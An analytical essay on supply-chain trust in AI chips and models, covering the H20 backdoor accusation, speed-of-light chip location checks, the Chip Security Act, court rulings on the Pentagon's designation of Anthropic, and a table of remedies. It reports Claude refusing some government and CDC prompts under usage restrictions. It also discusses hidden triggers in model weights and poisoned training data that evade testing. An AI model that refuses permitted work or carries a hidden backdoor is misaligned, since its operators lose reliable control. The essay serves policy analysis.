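On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had made less powerful to comply with American export rules. The regulator published no test results, but cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking on exported chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

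The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, then ran a commentary titled "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" Lingua Sinica, a newsletter on Chinese media, cites David Bandurski's argument that the commentary's context showed it was not the serious rebuke many outsiders took it for.

Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. In a blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, also argued against adding any. He wrote that hackers could find and exploit a secret control, and that it would destroy trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found flaws.

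The Juniper case supports Reber's argument, because the intruders took over a suspect design already in the product. But the argument applies much more strongly to a remote shutdown than to a location check, which reveals where a chip is without giving anyone control of it.

Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that American officials had secretly hidden trackers in certain shipments of AI servers to see whether buyers diverted them to China. This resembles the NSA's interception of network equipment in transit more than a flaw built into every H20. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to stop work on it. China also wanted to promote its own chips, so its reaction is weak evidence that it had found anything wrong with the H20.

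One kind of location check relies on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 2,000 kilometres in both directions, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least

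2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds.

A smuggler can delay the chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner. Disconnecting the chip would avoid the check, but the missing reply would itself be suspicious.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The options include these timed signals, inspections and statements by the companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March 2026 an industry association that includes Nvidia called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing.

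Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version of the bill allows "periodic" inspections. A smuggler who knew the schedule could move chips back before the inspectors arrived. The bill also gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. In November negotiators were still deciding whether to include it in the annual defence bill.

Without waiting for the law, Nvidia said at the start of December that "neocloud" companies outside the United States, which rent out AI computing power, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies the chips' identity and location for audits by the US Commerce Department (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman,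 *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

A location check cannot detect a Chinese company renting chips located in a permitted country. The Commerce Department announced a separate rule on this kind of remote access in November.

The tool gives an American agency information about foreign customers' equipment. Because Nvidia announced it, it is not a backdoor, and it is not evidence that the H20 contained one. But a Chinese buyer who judged suppliers by their capabilities and their governments, as the United States judged Kaspersky, would have grounds to avoid Nvidia's chips.

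China has since made a similar accusation about software. In July 2026 its industry ministry said that some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had a "security back-door vulnerability" that could send users' data to a remote server without consent. It told users to uninstall those versions or upgrade, which suggests that it was worried about particular versions, since a newer one would be no safer if Anthropic were planting backdoors on purpose. Anthropic did not respond to CNBC's request for comment.

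### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. From March 2025 the military used Anthropic's model Claude under a policy that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop its other restrictions but kept these two. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk.

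The department issued designations under two laws. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found one of the designations unlawful. According to its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government first argued that Anthropic kept backdoor access to Claude after it was installed on national security systems, but later backed away from this claim, and nobody now disputes that Anthropic has no such access.

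The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. The court ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Days before the designation, Hegseth had suggested using an emergency law to treat Anthropic as essential to national security. The court found that suggestion inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

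On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies on Anthropic's open influence over Claude, not on hidden access. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and its restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. The majority accepted that this left the department unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

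The California court had examined one such case, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the CDC, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice.

The laws' wording may explain part of the disagreement. The law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. A company that openly trains its model to refuse some requests does not look like an adversary, but it does manipulate the product if that phrase is read broadly.

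That reading is too broad because it covers every developer that trains a model to refuse anything. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That description applies equally to the technology of Anthropic's competitors. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). CCIA, a technology industry association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves government contractors uncertain.

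The Pentagon has a good reason to avoid a product that might refuse an order during an operation, and the California court agreed that it may choose another supplier. But the designation also restricts what contractors can use in their work for the department, and it puts an open disagreement about contract terms in the same legal category as secret sabotage.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also said the Pentagon had changed its case and was now worried about what the company could alter before delivering each new version. Crypto AG's owners kept their access by altering new versions in this way, so the worry is reasonable in principle, but it applies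 to any supplier. The request was still pending in mid-November.

### What each remedy would catch

| Remedy | What it helps against | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Banning a supplier | Sabotage by the supplier or on its government's orders | Renamed copies, and poisoned web pages in other companies' training data |
| Standard tests | Weak safeguards, censorship and careless code | Triggers that the testers don't try |
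| Access to the weights | Secret changes after delivery | A flaw already in the weights |
| Running the model in isolation | Remote shutdown and data sent to the supplier | Triggers in the customer's own documents, and faulty code that staff install elsewhere |
| Using several suppliers | One supplier's refusal, shutdown or sabotage | A flaw that the suppliers share |

A ban on open-weight models is hard to enforce because the government cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests barring American companies from hosting Chinese models, under the same power that the Commerce Department used against Kaspersky. This would affect large cloud services much more than companies that run their own copies. The article argues that the government should publish test results first, since a ban without evidence looks arbitrary, and estimates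 that regular testing would cost $60 million a year.

It also proposes treating any model that passes a set of standards as safe, and counts backdoors among the things testers can measure. That is too optimistic, because auditors have often missed planted flaws in experiments.

Access to the weights also lets a customer decide when to change versions. The Pentagon could address much of its concern about new versions of Claude by testing each one and keeping the old one until the new one passes. Testing would probably reveal an ordinary refusal, but it could miss behavior that appears only in response to a hidden trigger.

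Isolation already protects the Pentagon from some kinds of interference. Anthropic says it cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the model is running on classified systems. A Chinese data centre could protect itself from a remote shutdown in the same way, but its chips then could not respond to an American location check. Isolation also doesn't stop sabotage that arrives with the product or on a memory stick, as Stuxnet probably did at Natanz.

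Using several suppliers is the best protection against a refusal or a sudden cut-off. It can also expose sabotage, if one model checks another's code. Suppose each of two models has a 2% chance of containing a particular backdoor. If the models are independent, the chance that both contain it is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

If the second model is a renamed copy of the first, the chance is still 2%. Cursor's users could not have known that its model shared a base with Moonshot's until an outsider identified the base. With an accurate bill of materials, a buyer could see whether two models share a base.
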